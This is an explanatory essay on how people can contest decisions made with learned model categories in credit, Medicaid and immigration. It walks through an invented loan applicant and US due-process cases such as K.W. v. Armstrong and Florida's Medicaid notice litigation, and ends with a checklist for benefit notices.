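# Making a model's learned categories contestable by the people they are applied to

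## Learned categories and what it means to contest one

A learned category is a grouping of people that a model forms or applies because of patterns in its training data, whether or not anyone has named it. A model here is a program that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a number or a label, such as the probability that she will repay a loan, a level of home care, or a flag for closer checks. Governments use these models to set benefits and sort immigration cases, and lenders use them to approve or refuse credit. Some of the groupings come from a statute or a policy manual, but others come from the data, and the official who signs a refusal may not have a name for them.

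Contesting a decision means arguing that it is wrong and trying to get it reversed. This is fairly simple when someone can read the reason for the decision, but harder when the reason is a pattern a model has learned.

### From a person's records to a decision

Ines, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a $9,000 car loan. The bank's recorded data about her includes her salary payments, card purchases, rent, debts and address history. Its software turns some of this data into features, which are the separate inputs to a model. Her income is $3,200 a month and her recorded debt payments are $1,440, so the model receives a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. Another feature is the 14 months she has lived at her address. The debt figure is wrong because the bank's file still lists a loan of $320 a month that Ines finished paying off in the spring. Her true ratio is 35%.

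Most credit models calculate a score directly from the features. Some newer systems first feed raw transactions into a neural network, a large set of linked calculations whose settings come from training on examples. The network turns the transactions into a learned representation, the internal numbers that stand for a person before any score exists. A learned representation in the form of a list of numbers is called an embedding. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), which applied the method to whole life histories, compares a person's embedding to a vector that summarises an entire text.

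Learned categories are already in commercial use. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that the digital bank Nubank runs on all its customers in one market. Each transaction becomes a short string of tokens: one for money in or out, one of 21 for the size of the amount, others for the month, day and weekday, and then the words of the description. The network first learns to predict the next token in customers' histories, much as a language model predicts the next word. The bank then takes the network's internal numbers at the last token, the only point where it has processed the customer's full history, and trains a further small network to reduce them to a score. The bank also adds conventional features at this stage. The paper reports a 1.25% relative improvement in AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks people who default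 above people who do not. That is a small gain for each decision, and it makes part of the score depend on numbers that have no names.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network at Revolut, another digital bank, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records. The events include payments, in-app navigation and customer communications. The network's internal vectors hold 192 to 1,024 numbers, depending on model size. A simple linear model on top of them performed strongly at credit scoring, though only in offline tests. The same network was also used to detect fraud and predict who would respond to messages, so a grouping it did not learn for any particular decision could affect several.

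Suppose Ines's bank uses a network of this kind. It returns a score of 0.77, the estimated probability that she will repay. The bank's threshold for approval is 0.80, so a loan officer signs the refusal. The officer may have little influence on the outcome. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a US workshop on contesting government decisions, gives the example of an applicant with a credit score of 580 and an officer who may approve only scores above 580. The officer formally makes the final decision, but the algorithm's score determines it.

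### Where the categories enter

Categories enter this path at four places, and different people are responsible for each.

The legal category is the one that legislators, regulators or managers wrote down and that the decision is supposed to be about, such as "eligible", "creditworthy" or "medically necessary". Landau and colleagues insist that the factors inside an automated system must never displace it. If the standard is medical necessity, a claimant must remain free to prove it with facts the system never collected.

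No dataset has a column for "creditworthy", so the bank needs a target label, a recorded outcome for the model to predict. Ines's bank chose "ninety days late within the first year". Under that label, a borrower who fell behind during a hospital stay and then paid in full counts as a defaulter. Passi and Barocas (2019, *Problem Formulation and Fairness*) spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a car-financing project. They found that the team repeatedly negotiated what the model should predict, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. They also point out that developers usually test a model against outcomes labelled in the same way as the training data, so the test cannot reveal whether the labels are wrong. If Ines disputed the label, the bank could answer with an excellent accuracy figure that measures only how well the model predicts that label. The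 figure would not measure the label's construct validity, which is how well it captures creditworthiness.

A model can also group people inside its representation. Learning from examples always means judging a person by others who resemble her. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because he owns a bright red sports car and owners of such cars have more accidents. He can at least name the group and object to his place in it. In an embedding, Ines may sit close to customers whose wages arrive irregularly and whose rent leaves late in the month, or to people who share something that no phrase describes. The grouping may also overlap heavily with nationality or race, even if the model has no input labeled as either.

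The last category is the band in which the score falls. Ines's bank calls everyone below 0.80 "high risk", so the same label covers Ines at 0.77 and another applicant at 0.31. Someone chose this category rather than discovering it in the data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the threshold as an ethical choice, because it fixes how many mistakes of each kind the decision maker will accept.

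### Written rules, fitted formulas and neural networks

How much of this Ines can see depends on the kind of system that assessed her. A written rule is a condition that people wrote and programmers coded, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income". Ines can read it, check it against her bank statements and point to the loan she has paid off. Written rules go wrong too. The textbook chapter describes a home-care assessment, involving no machine learning, in which the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

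A fitted formula also has named inputs, but its weights come from data. A lender might award points for income, debt ratio and months at an address, and use a statistical procedure to choose the points that best match past repayment. If applicants get fewer points for a short stay at an address, even this formula has a learned category, recent movers, although nobody wrote a policy on them. Anyone with the formula can see this from one weight, and can redo Ines's sum with the correct debt ratio. Many lenders instead use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of a great many small yes-or-no splits. The inputs still have names, but nobody could do the sum by hand.

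When the model is a neural network that reads raw transactions, the numbers in Ines's embedding don't even have names. Correcting a single payment may change many of them at once, and she would learn nothing from a list of weights.

Most of the court cases concern written rules and formulas. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects several, including two over Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Arkansas used a scoring tool that sharply cut home-care hours, and in a 2023 settlement the state agreed to pay damages and to explain future reductions in detail. Idaho's health department lost a long dispute over a tool that set care budgets, and in March 2025 a court found it in contempt for its delays in correcting the problems. These cases will stay relevant, since Landau and colleagues expected many government systems to rely on simpler techniques even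 ten years later. But a state can explain a decision in detail only if somebody can describe the tool's inputs, and neither case settles what such an explanation would contain if the state had used an embedding.

### Contestation, explanation, recourse and justification

Writers on the subject often use these words loosely, and an organisation can offer one of the four things while appearing to offer another. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish them most carefully, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They call a decision contestable when the person receives information she can use as a basis for demanding its revocation, which here includes a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. Contestation is the act of making that demand.

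The word "information" is deliberate because it covers more than explanation. A statement that the model's output about Ines is highly uncertain would not explain the model's reasoning, but it could help her case. An explanation can also be accurate but useless. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that the lender refused her for a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, but who still cannot check the figures or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart identifies five points at which a challenge can fail, the first of which is opacity. A person may also have reasons without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, or standards without a remedy.

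Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Its usual tool is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because the person accepts the refusal as sound and wants advice. Contestation is adversarial, because the person is challenging a past decision she thinks is mistaken, and the organisation may prefer that she not find the mistake. The two also require different facts, since good recourse advice names things a person can change, while many of the strongest grounds for a challenge are things she cannot change, such as race or age.

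Ines's case shows how advice can hide an error. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with a debt ratio under 40%, she will see at once that the file must be wrong, because her ratio is 35%. But if it tells her that two more years at her address would have been enough, which may be equally true, she will wait without noticing the error. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage applicant and recommend showing applicants the record and asking them whether it is correct, which is much simpler than giving them a better explanation.

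Justifying a model means showing that, as a whole, it is reliable and fair enough for anyone to use on this population. The organisation bears this burden, though experts produce most of the evidence. Whether a model is justified does not determine whether it is right about Ines.

Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, under which the information is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, under which it is enough to reverse the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the triggering standard. That is a reasonable definition, but it is looser than a refused applicant would like. Ines needs to meet the overturn standard to get the car. She could meet the triggering standard, wait two months for the review and receive the same refusal from an officer who looked at the same score.

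### What a person can dispute

Ines could direct her challenge at five different things, and each calls for different material.

| Object of the dispute | What Ines might claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact | The file lists a loan that she has paid off | The file, and her own statements |
| The inference from the facts | Her pay looks irregular because she teaches on term contracts, and she has never missed a payment | Facts the model lacked; results for people in her position |
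| The category itself | Being ninety days late once is a poor measure of creditworthiness, or people on term contracts are not a risk group | An account of what the category contains and what it measures |
| The threshold | At 0.80 the bank refuses too many people who would repay | Error rates at different thresholds |
| The use of a model at all | No score should settle a matter of this kind | The governing law; evidence on the whole system |

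Freiesleben and colleagues formalize the first two rows. Let y be 1 if Ines would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank's principle is to lend to people who will repay, so the correct decision is y. The bank cannot observe y, so its rule is to approve if p(x) > τ, where x is her true features, p(x) is the probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold. It does not know p or x exactly either, so it checks whether p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its estimate of p and x̃ is the features on file. A wrong record makes x̃ differ from x, and a faulty inference makes p̂ differ from p. If either difference changes the outcome, the decision is "epistemically contestable". If the decision does not match y, it is "normatively contestable", which is the stronger ground for reversal.

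Suppose Ines's file were correct and her score exact. Of every 100 applicants like her, 77 would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. Each refusal applies the threshold properly, but 77 of them are still wrong by the bank's own principle. Checking the calculation would not help those 77 people. They would need to bring a fact from outside the model. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model flags a vegan for chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. That pattern is sound in general, but it does not hold for him because he has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much iron.

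The lower rows of the table are more controversial. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a person may attack the threshold or the decision maker's principle, but they set those disputes aside as arguments about ethics. Huang and Grote treat the use of the model as a matter of justification, not contestation. Both choices make the definitions clean but fit the litigation less well. People in Arkansas and Idaho went to court because a tool had cut or capped their own care, and their cases led to changes to the system for everyone. A person facing a bad decision will use whichever argument reverses it. Sometimes that argument has nothing to do with the model, as when an official misreads a sound recommendation, an error that Landau and colleagues also list.

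Whether Ines, or a benefit claimant in her position, can make any of these arguments depends on a legal question and a technical one. The legal question is what process the organisation owes her. *Challenging the Machine*, a short statement from the Stanford research centre CISAC, emphasises that for much US government decision-making the Constitution requires notice that a person can understand and a chance to object. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government. A private lender is bound by statutes instead. The technical question is whether anyone can show Ines a learned representation in a form that supports a challenge, as they can write down a recorded fact or a named input for her to check.

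## Working out what process is owed when a benefit is cut

When a US state cuts a benefit, the Fourteenth Amendment usually requires procedural due process, which means notice and some form of hearing before or after the state takes away liberty or property. Courts ask, in order, whether the person has an interest that the Constitution protects, what notice would allow her to respond, and how much of a hearing the situation calls for. Judges developed the test decades before states automated their eligibility decisions, but lawyers have used it successfully against a budget formula in Idaho and against eligibility software in Tennessee and Florida.

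### The constitutional test

A person has a property interest in a benefit if the law entitles her to it whenever she meets the conditions, but not if officials may grant or withhold it as they like. Someone who already receives Medicaid has such an interest. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant does.

In K.W. v. Armstrong, the Idaho case, the state argued that calculating lower care budgets had deprived nobody of property, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the participants had a property interest in their benefits and that a reduction deprived them of it. A state could make Idaho's argument about almost any scoring system by calling the score preliminary and saying that the real cut comes later.

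The law on notice starts with Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank (1950). A bank that managed a pooled trust fund asked a court to approve its accounts and notified the beneficiaries through a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that notice must be reasonably calculated, in all the circumstances, to inform people of the proceeding and give them a chance to object. The advertisement did not meet that standard for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank had.

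Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) applied due process to welfare. New York City stopped payments first and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Court required the hearing to come first, because a person cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits. She must receive timely notice detailing the reasons. She must be able to present her own evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial official, who decides only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing. The Court had in mind complaints that the agency has the facts wrong or has misapplied the rules to them.

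Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) supplies the method for deciding how much process to require beyond that. George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability payments after officials reviewed a questionnaire and his medical reports, and he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
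- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that doctors' reports were reliable enough that an oral hearing before the payments stopped would add little. He could still have a full hearing afterward.

The second factor matters most when a state uses a formula. If a safeguard would reduce wrong decisions from 15% to 5% in a program of 3,600 people, it would prevent 360 wrong decisions, and the court has to decide whether that is worth the cost. Judges rarely have such figures and don't do this calculation. But a state that wants a court to trust its tool as the Supreme Court trusted the doctors in Eldridge's case is making a claim about the tool's error rate, and the other side can check that claim.

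All this concerns decisions about one person's case, and the Constitution gives people much less protection against a general rule. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and the Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings and that their remedy was political. A learned category fits neither the individual decision nor the general rule well. It applies to everyone in a program, as a rule does, but no legislature debated it, and a claimant may first encounter it when it reduces her own benefit.

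### Idaho's budget formula

K.W. v. Armstrong is a class action by adults with developmental disabilities who live in their own homes or in the community instead of an institution. About 3,600 people were in the program. Idaho's Medicaid agency gives each of them a yearly budget, and their services must fit within it. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill described the calculation in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visits the person, completes an inventory of needs about six pages long, and types the answers into a form. Software starts with a fixed sum, the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer:

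budget = constant + adjustment for answer 1 + adjustment for answer 2 + …

For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. Her age subtracted $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before counting the remaining answers. For help with toileting, the assessor chose among four levels from "independent" to "total support", and higher levels of need brought more money.

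The department had built the tool by running statistical software on past records. The deduction for K.C.'s age was therefore a learned category in a fitted formula, based on a pattern in data about other people.

At first the participants did not have the list of amounts. The department called the formula a trade secret, and the plaintiffs needed a court order to get the documents behind their budgets. After the two sides settled the point, *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (Winmill, 2016) made access permanent. It declared that people could inspect and copy the budget-tool information unredacted, except for details that identify a participant and lawfully privileged material, and that the state's public-records exemption for trade secrets did not cover the information.

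#### Three notices that failed

In July 2011 Idaho changed the tool's variables, weights and constant, and many budgets fell. The notices gave only the new amount, according to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage. A participant whose needs had stayed the same could not tell whether the assessor had made a mistake or the state had changed the formula. The court restored budgets to their earlier levels and barred reductions until it had approved a proper notice.

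The court rejected three versions of the notice. The first did not explain the reductions, and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit agreed that participants needed enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense". The second listed factors that might have affected a budget. In a ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Winmill objected that it did not explain which factors had actually affected each person.

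The third version came closer. It had boxes for the assessor to tick and space to describe changes in the person's scores. If the assessor had seen that a man was now better at dressing, and wrote that down, the notice would satisfy the Constitution. But one box covered changes that the assessor had "observed or verified", so she could tick it after relying entirely on a relative's comment, without mentioning the comment. The man would not know why she thought he had improved. Winmill suggested separate boxes, with a line for explaining how the assessor verified the change. Both sides accepted that the notice did not have to attach the evidence.

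Participants were therefore entitled to know what had changed in their own case and what the assessor had relied on. This requires much less than explaining the full formula, but more than listing possible factors.

#### An unreliable tool and a weak appeal

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho then examined whether the amounts were sound. The department had begun with 3,512 records. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous, and many of the rest had incomplete payment totals or identification numbers that matched nothing in its systems. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The opinion puts the loss at 66%, which fits only if the first 1,300 discarded records are excluded from the count.) One region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

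Idaho replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown errors and poor quality control. He was right to separate data quality from sample size, because a large enough sample can still be biased.

The most damaging figures came from the department's own staff. A program manager estimated that about 15% of participants had budgets that might need an increase, and a research analyst estimated that up to 10% had inadequate budgets. Those percentages amount to roughly 360 to 540 people. Idaho pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that didn't help participants whose budgets were too small.

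These were officials' estimates, since the department had never counted the inadequate budgets. The department knew that the tool needed annual recalibration but had not done it, and during the lawsuit it stopped testing the tool altogether on legal advice. The other evidence came from an earlier procedure called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. Before Idaho abolished the procedure, 62% of the budgets reviewed increased. That figure does not measure the tool's overall error rate, because people who seek a review are more likely than others to have an inadequate budget.

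The replacement was much weaker. One of two program managers reviewed the file and could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. If she refused, the participant learned of the refusal but not the reason. A hearing officer could send a service plan back for another review but could not change a budget.

Few participants could manage this alone. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that hearings usually took two to four hours, after many hours of preparation, and that most of her clients could not read the notice. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked the program manager how the department made sure that someone without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal. She replied that she was not aware "that we do anything".

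Participants also could not copy the assessment booklet or use it at a hearing, though they could look at it. The publisher feared that copying would hurt its sales and let people prepare for the test. Assessors scored dozens of everyday tasks in the booklet, transferred the scores to worksheets by hand and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Here Winmill applied Mathews directly. The booklet's scores strongly affected the budget, and a clerical or substantive error was quite likely. Participants could not prove an error because the ban kept them from showing the booklet to the hearing officer. A protective order limited to the scoring pages would address most of the publisher's concern. The ban therefore violated due process, though the parties were still litigating over the assessment manual in 2023. The undefined "health and safety" standard also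 failed the Mathews test. Writing a definition would take some work, but it would also shorten hearings.

Winmill went further and held that the tool's unreliability itself arbitrarily deprived people of property. He ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days: to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to secure each of them a competent helper before any reduction took effect, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. The last requirement is the most important part of the case for learned categories, because it let participants challenge the formula as well as their own entries in it. But it did not set anyone's correct budget. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that in 2024, with no fair replacement yet in use, the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

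### Tennessee's missing categories

A.M.C. v. Smith concerned TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, which covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 the state introduced a computer system that checks each member against dozens of eligibility categories, all written by legislators and regulators rather than learned from data. After a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects had kept the system from consistently considering every category, even when the state had the necessary information.

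This is hard for a claimant to detect, as one of the program's categories illustrates. A person who became disabled before age 22 may lose Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit, because she starts to receive Social Security when a parent dies. The state must then ignore her Social Security income when deciding whether she qualifies for Medicaid. If the software skips this category, she may receive a letter saying her income is too high. The figure in the letter may be accurate, so she would have to know about the exception to see that the decision was wrong.

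The notices made such errors harder to find. They stated that TennCare had considered all bases of eligibility, all program rules and all the facts, which the court found misleading. They cited a 95-page compendium of regulations to support the decision, and the court held that this violated both the Medicaid Act and the Constitution. They also omitted two ways people could save their coverage: an exception for those with good cause for missing a requirement, and a 90-day period in which those who had failed to send documents could still send them and have their cases reconsidered.

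Under the state's "valid factual dispute" policy, TennCare refused hearings to members who appealed but had not, in its view, raised a factual dispute that could change the outcome. The court struck the policy down because it kept people from hearings that the law guaranteed them. The court did not accept the plaintiffs' separate objection to notices that told members to describe the reasons and facts behind an appeal. An agency may therefore ask what a person disputes, but it may not deny her the hearing because she answers poorly. This distinction would help someone facing a learned category, who may know that a decision is wrong long before she can say where the error is.

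### Florida's missing figures

Chianne D. v. Harris began in August 2023, while Florida was reviewing the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid after the pandemic. The state reviewed more than 4 million people in about a year. The class consists of people it found ineligible because of income, in notices that left out either their individual income figure or the limit the state had applied. A subclass received notices that did not even identify income as the reason (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, 2026). According to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written for one of the legal groups that brought the case, the letters also omitted household size and the income calculation.

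Without those figures, a mother whose file still lists a job she has left cannot spot the error, and she may assume that the state knows the rules better than she does. Ines would likewise miss the paid-off loan if her bank mentioned only her time at her address.

Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled for the class on January 6, 2026. The plaintiffs had dropped their Medicaid Act claim in July 2025, so the ruling rests on the Constitution alone, and its reasoning could extend to other benefits. She required the state to stop income-based terminations until it had corrected the notices. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court refused to suspend her order. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), Florida then had until May 1 to send corrected notices to the people who were without coverage or reinstate them.

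#### Florida's defense

At the appeal hearing in August, Florida's lawyer argued that the Constitution required a notice to give only the intended action, the date and a statement of the reason. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *Chianne D. Fact Sheet* (2026), the state also argued that the law presumes people know the rules, and that anyone who wants the facts of her own case can ask the call center or a local office. The state said that adding case-specific details would be an "extra-large project" and would take money and staff from other work, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026).

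Morales Howard found that the details were already in the state's computers, although the template would have to change. She also found that people could not reliably get their income information elsewhere and that the call center was understaffed. WLRN's *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters* (2026) reports that the appeals judges were just as unconvinced. Judge Barbara Lagoa asked how she would "know what to challenge" without knowing the income figure the state had used. She added that the state's own lawyers would object to a trial judge's order that said only "denied", because they would have nothing to appeal.

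The State of Florida's *States Initial Brief* (2026) also made a more technical argument, that the trial judge had followed decisions from other circuits that used the Mathews balance when Mullane was the proper standard for notice. Dusenbery v. United States (2002) gives this some support, because the Supreme Court used Mullane rather than Mathews to decide whether the government had done enough to notify a prisoner. But that dispute was about delivering the notice, and Florida's letters had arrived. Mullane also covers whether notice gives people a chance to object, so it is hard to see how a letter that conceals the figure in dispute could pass under either standard.

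On November 4, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit affirmed a ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that Florida must tell people what figures it used before ending their coverage because of income. The notices had been so confusing that state employees sometimes could not tell whose coverage was ending.

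By then Florida had already rewritten the notices. The state told the court in its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) that it had used the same mainframe for 35 years to decide eligibility and produce the notices. A 2018 study had reported criticisms of the notices. Yet Venkatasubban found in July 2026 that the repair the state had described as unworkable had taken only months under a court order. Class members had waited almost two and a half years from the complaint to the ruling. An agency's estimate of the burden of adding missing information to its notices deserves some skepticism when that information is a number in its own database.

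### Challenging the formula itself

People receiving home care in Arkansas challenged the state's scoring tool in federal and state court. In Jacobs v. Gillespie (2016), the federal case, they objected to the notices that told them about their reduced hours. In Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood, the state case, they argued that the department had adopted the tool without properly notifying the public and inviting comment. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favor in 2017, and in 2018 a trial judge barred the department from using the tool until it had properly notified the public and invited comment.

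The Ledgerwood argument partly fills the gap that Bi-Metallic leaves. An individual may have no constitutional right to a hearing about a general rule, but administrative law often requires an agency to publish the rule and accept comments before using it. If a formula's weights are in effect a rule, people can dispute the category before the agency uses it to cut anyone's care. This works only if they know the formula exists and someone can describe it to the public.

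US law has one set of safeguards for making general rules and another for deciding individual cases. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems do both at once without being subject to either set of safeguards. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change it, and the software then applies the altered version to everyone, with no public comment and no official deciding each case. Citron reported that programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules in Colorado's benefits system.

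She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail any reliance on a computer's result. She also argued that the Mathews balancing test undervalues software repairs. A court usually compares the cost of a safeguard with its benefit to people like the one before it, but a single repair to an automated system, such as a correction to Florida's template, benefits everyone the system will assess. Automated systems in Michigan and Australia later produced false debts on a large scale, showing how much harm such errors can do when they are left uncorrected.

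### What carries over to a learned category

Tennessee and Florida used written rules, and Idaho used a simple formula with named inputs, so none of the courts had to decide what notice a state owes when it relies on an embedding.

The first step of the test applies easily to decisions made with a model, because the property interest comes from the benefit, not from how it is calculated. A state could still argue that a model's output deprives nobody of anything. That may be correct if the model only selects files for closer checking, but it is much less convincing if payments stop during the check or if staff rarely depart from the score.

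Florida's duty to disclose its figures also applies to learned models, since even a neural network uses recorded facts as input, and a claimant can check those. But disclosure would not help someone the model has put in the wrong group even though all their records are accurate.

The duty to give an individual reason is harder to apply. In Idaho the assessor could write down a specific change, such as an improvement in the person's ability to dress. With an embedding, there may be no such description. "Your account activity resembles that of higher-risk households" would have much the same defect as Idaho's second notice, which mentioned possible factors and left people to guess which ones applied. An agency could calculate and list the records that most influenced the score. These rulings do not answer the technical question of whether that list would be accurate enough to support a defense.

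Idaho's first notice raises another problem for agencies that retrain their models. The 2011 reductions followed a change in the formula, so a participant's budget could fall even though nothing in her life had changed. The true reason for such a cut is that the agency changed its tool. Retraining a neural network can change how it represents every person at once. If that lowers a claimant's award, a notice that gives her circumstances as the cause would mislead her.

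A state can reasonably argue that using a category no one can put into words is compatible with Winmill's demand for written standards, because the statute sets the standard and the score is only evidence of whether a claimant meets it. This argument works if claimants can use other evidence to show that they meet the standard, as Landau and colleagues insist. If the reviewer only looks at the same score again, the state is using the unwritten category as its standard.

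The judge's order to test the tool may be the holding that applies best to other cases, since an error rate can discredit a model that nobody can interpret. But measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer in a sample of cases. Idaho's plaintiffs could cite a human review that had changed 62% of the budgets it examined. If a state never has a person assess the same cases independently, its opponents may have no comparable evidence.

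The burden on the government could favor either side. Florida lost its argument about burden because its figures were already in its computers. A state with a neural network could truthfully say that no stored explanation exists and that producing one would be expensive and uncertain. But the state chose the network, and due process has never allowed an agency to withhold a reason because its own procedure failed to produce one. The courts in Idaho and Florida stopped reductions until the state could give valid notice. A court could likewise leave a claimant's benefit in place until the state can explain the cut. Or it might accept an approximate explanation along with a generous hearing, much as the Court in Mathews accepted a later hearing because it trusted the medical reports.

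Even a perfect notice only helps a person meet what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard. To meet the overturn standard, she also needs access to the record, a written test to satisfy, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. Idaho's participants had none of these.

### A checklist for a benefit notice

Items 1 to 8 follow from the rulings above or from the ordinary rules on Medicaid hearings. Items 9 and 10 extend their reasoning to systems that use a learned category.

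1. **The action.** Name each person whose benefit will change, and give the old amount, the new amount and the date.
2. **The figures.** Print the income, household size and other facts that the agency used, with the source and date of each one. Show the calculation and the limit.
3. **The individual reason.** State what changed in this person's case. If an assessor relied on a document or on somebody's comment, identify it.
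4. **Changes to the tool.** If the amount fell because the agency altered a formula or retrained a model, say so, and do not attribute the reduction to the person's circumstances.
5. **The rule.** Cite the particular provision and explain it in a sentence or two. Do not cite a whole body of regulations.
6. **Other routes to eligibility.** List the categories that the agency actually checked. Do not claim to have considered everything unless the system has done so.
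7. **The challenge.** Explain how to request a hearing, the deadline, the exceptions for good cause, any period for late documents, and how to keep the benefit during an appeal. Invite the person to say what she disputes, but do not make the hearing depend on her answer.
8. **The record and help.** Say how to get the full file, including the assessment and the formula, in time to use them. Give the name of someone who can assist, and make sure that person has agreed to do it.
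9. **The model's part in the decision.** State that the agency used a model, what result it gave, what threshold applied and what a human reviewer did with the result. Describe any learned category that affected the outcome, and if nobody can describe it, do not reduce the benefit on that ground.
10. **A test with a planted error.** Before using the notice, give it to people like those who will receive it, along with a sample case that contains a wrong income figure or a missing household member. If most of them cannot find the mistake, rewrite the notice.

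## Working out what process is owed in immigration decisions

A Medicaid recipient has a right to a hearing because of the benefit she already receives. In immigration cases, the right depends mainly on where a person is and how she got there. The Fifth Amendment holds the federal government to the same duty of due process as the states, and the Supreme Court applies it to everyone inside the country, including people who entered unlawfully. Someone stopped at the border gets much less protection, and a visa applicant abroad gets almost none.

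### How the person's position changes her rights

| Position | What US law gives her | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent resident, including one returning from a short trip | Notice and a hearing, in an amount set by the Mathews balance | Landon v. Plasencia (1982) |
| Person in ordinary removal proceedings | A hearing before an immigration judge and a reasonable chance to examine the evidence, but no lawyer at public expense | Immigration and Nationality Act |
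| Person detained during those proceedings | A custody decision by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), then, if she is eligible for bond, a request to an immigration judge | The same act |
| New arrival stopped at or just inside the border | Only the procedure that Congress has provided | Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam (2020) |
| Visa applicant abroad | No constitutional right to enter, and almost no court review of a refusal | Department of State v. Muñoz (2024) |

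Guirguis (2026), in *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence*, argues too broadly that asylum seekers have the same due process protections as anyone who has already entered the country. Agents arrested Vijayakumar Thuraissigiam about 25 yards past the border, and the Supreme Court treated him as if he were still outside.

A visa applicant may learn very little about why he was refused. In the Muñoz case, a consular officer refused a visa to a Salvadoran man married to an American, citing only a statutory provision about unlawful activity. The couple had to sue to find out that the officer believed he belonged to a gang, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that his wife had no constitutional interest that entitled her to a fuller explanation. But people already in the country are entitled to notice they can use. In A.A.R.P. v. Trump (2025), the Court held that about 24 hours' notice of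 removal, without information on how to contest it, was inadequate.

The government can also change the legal category of a whole group. In 2025 it began treating many long-settled people who had entered unlawfully as applicants for admission. Although nothing in their files had changed, they could no longer ask a judge to release them on bond. *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the federal court in Nevada, quotes an earlier ruling's statement that every district court to consider the government's reading of the law had rejected it. By early 2026, appeals courts had disagreed with one another about that reading.

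### The US detention risk tool

In 2013 ICE began using software that rated each arrested person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public, and recommended what to do with them. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's 2020 ruling in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*) describes how the tool changed in New York. According to the complaint, it could at first recommend release, release on bond, detention, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation.

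Before June 6, 2017, ICE's New York office released or set bond for 409 of the 874 people whom the tool rated low on both risks, or 47%. Afterward it did so for 12 of 322, or under 4%. A detainee could not have fixed this by correcting her file, because the tool had already put her in the right category and ICE had changed how it treated people in that category.

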